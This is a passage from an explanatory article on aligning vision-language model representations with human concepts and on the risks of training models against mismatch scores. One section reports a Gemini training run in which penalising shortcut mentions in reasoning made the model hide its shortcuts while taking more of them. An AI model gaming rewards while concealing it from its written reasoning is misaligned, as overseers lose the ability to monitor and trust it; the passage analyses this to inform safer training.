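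*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) used judgments like these to train vision models. People organise concepts in a hierarchy, so that two breeds of dog are close, a dog and a wolf are further apart, and a dog and a sofa are further still. Vision models often capture some of these levels but not others. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgments, then used it to fine-tune existing vision models. The fine-tuned models agreed with people more often, learned new categories better from a few examples, and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images.

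The most encouraging evidence for an internal target is that training vision models for human-like similarity also improved results on tasks that the training didn't directly reward. But because the tests were of vision models, they don't show that a fused model built on such an encoder would describe images more faithfully.

Models also don't need human-like representations to perform well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) and found a U-shaped relationship, in which models that agreed with people a lot or very little tended to learn better from a few examples than those in between. Raising a model's agreement from low to moderate might therefore make it worse at this.

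Some researchers argue that shared concepts matter even more for values than for perception. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Ho and colleagues study systems that infer what people want from what they do. Suppose someone walks the long way home because they don't know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes they know about it will conclude that they enjoy the longer walk. The observer misjudges what the person values because they misunderstand how the person sees the situation. Rane and colleagues show mathematically how such errors arise, and propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

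Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested a related idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their systems repeatedly chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on people's judgments of those actions, covering ten aspects of values such as honesty and fairness. Systems whose measure of similarity was closer to people's learned more safely, choosing fewer actions that people disapproved of, and generalised better to new actions.

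A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose a system knows that people rate returning a lost wallet at +1 and stealing a purse at −1, and has to estimate the value of an untried action from its similarity to these two:

estimate = Σ (similarity × known value) ÷ Σ similarity

The new action is keeping a wallet found in the street. A system with human-like similarities might score its similarity to returning a wallet at 0.2 and to stealing a purse at 0.8, which gives an estimate of −0.6. A system that relies on shared words might reverse the two scores, because the descriptions of keeping and returning a wallet both contain the word "wallet". Its estimate would then be +0.6, and it would have to try the action to find out that people disapprove.

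In these experiments, the systems' only goal was to earn people's approval. Human-like representations helped them work out what people value, but that understanding wouldn't make a system with another goal care about those values, just as it doesn't make a con artist care.

A model can also get a high score by making the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the features that best explained odd-one-out choices. People relied mostly on what things are, while a vision network relied much more on how they look. Given a wolf, a dog and a sofa, both might pick the sofa, people because it isn't an animal and the network because it has no fur. If the choice were between a wolf, a hairless dog and a fur coat, people would then pick the coat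 and the network would pick the dog.

It is also unclear which people a model should match. A radiologist can tell apart shadows that look the same to most people. A model trained to match the average person's judgments of X-rays might learn to treat a tumour and a harmless shadow as alike.

### When the components agree on something false

Two components can match perfectly and still both be wrong, as in the fishmonger example. Both learn from human-produced data, much of it from the web, so they can easily acquire the same false associations.

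Increasing agreement between the vision and language components doesn't guarantee a correct result, even when one of them is right. Shu and colleagues give the example of a green tomato. The vision encoder detects that it is green, but the language model was trained mostly on text about red ones. Training could remove the conflict by adjusting the language model to account for green tomatoes, or by moving the image's vector towards those of red tomatoes. Both would improve a similarity score, but the second would make the model less faithful to the image.

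Models don't always answer more accurately from text, either. In the equation test by van Sprang and colleagues, InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% of the problems when they were given as text and 33.3% when they were given as pictures of text. If training had made its picture answers match its text answers, the model would have become more consistent but lost more than half of its correct answers to the pictures.

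Disagreement can also be a useful warning. Suppose researchers could get a separate yes/no answer from each component, and each was wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both would be right for 81% of questions and both wrong for 1%, so when they agreed, the answer would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time (1 ÷ 82). The other 18% would need checking. If training instead made the language component copy the vision component, they would always agree, but the answers would still be wrong 10% of the time and nothing would indicate which ones to check. Real components don't make independent errors, so comparing them would help less than in this example, but training them to agree could still remove that benefit.

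### Diagnosing and optimising

A developer can use a mismatch score to diagnose a finished model, for example by finding concepts that its components represent differently and then testing the model on those concepts. The developer can also train the model to improve the score. However, a score that works well for diagnosis may then stop working, because training can improve the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

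Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear case of this with written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

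*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model.

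The analogy with mismatch has limits. In Google's run, shortcuts still earned rewards and only evidence of them was penalised, so training favoured taking shortcuts without revealing them. Training a fused model to match images with text doesn't reward unfaithful answers in the same way. A model can also leave something out of its written reasoning and still do it, whereas the later layers of a fused model use the image vectors to produce the answer. Changing those vectors is more likely to change the model's behaviour, though not necessarily for the better.

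The penalty that Yang and colleagues added to LLaVA-1.5 shows how a score can improve for the wrong reason. It is the average squared distance between every image vector and every text vector in the matching caption, which is the sum of three parts:

penalty = squared mean gap + spread of the image vectors + spread of the text vectors

The text vectors don't change at this stage, so training can lower the penalty only by closing the gap or by making the image vectors more alike. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, a caption has two tokens at −1 and 1, and an image has two patches:

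| Image patches | Squared mean gap | Spread of image vectors | Spread of text vectors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| −1 and 1 (identical to the text) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 (identical to each other) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An image whose patches all have the same vector scores better than one whose patches match the caption exactly, although the model can no longer tell the patches apart. In real training, the usual captioning objective works against identical patch vectors, because the model has to keep enough detail to predict the caption.

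The model may still have lost some detail. After training with the penalty, it scored lower on eight of ten general benchmarks and higher on two. Most of the changes were small, and a single training run can't show which are due to chance. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. The penalty made unsafe answers less common but had no visible effect on hallucinations. The score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, was 28.0 before and 27.9 after.

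Yang and colleagues also tried adding a penalty in the second training stage, when the language model changes. The penalty could make the model collapse and stop producing useful answers, and even a very small one could make it less safe.

Choosing between finished models by their mismatch scores is a milder form of optimisation than training on them. Suppose a developer picks the best-scoring of 37 encoders, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with faithfulness. The best score will typically be about 2.1 standard deviations better than average. The chosen model's expected faithfulness will still be above average, but only by about 1.1 standard deviations, because part of its score reflects luck or factors other than faithfulness. Training is riskier because it can produce representations unlike those of any model in which researchers observed the correlation.

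Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training. For example, after training with a distance penalty, they could check the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which doesn't directly reward moving all the images closer to the text. MIR is a weaker check here because it includes the same mean gap that the penalty reduces. They would also need to test the model's answers on images with small or unexpected details, which both scores can miss.
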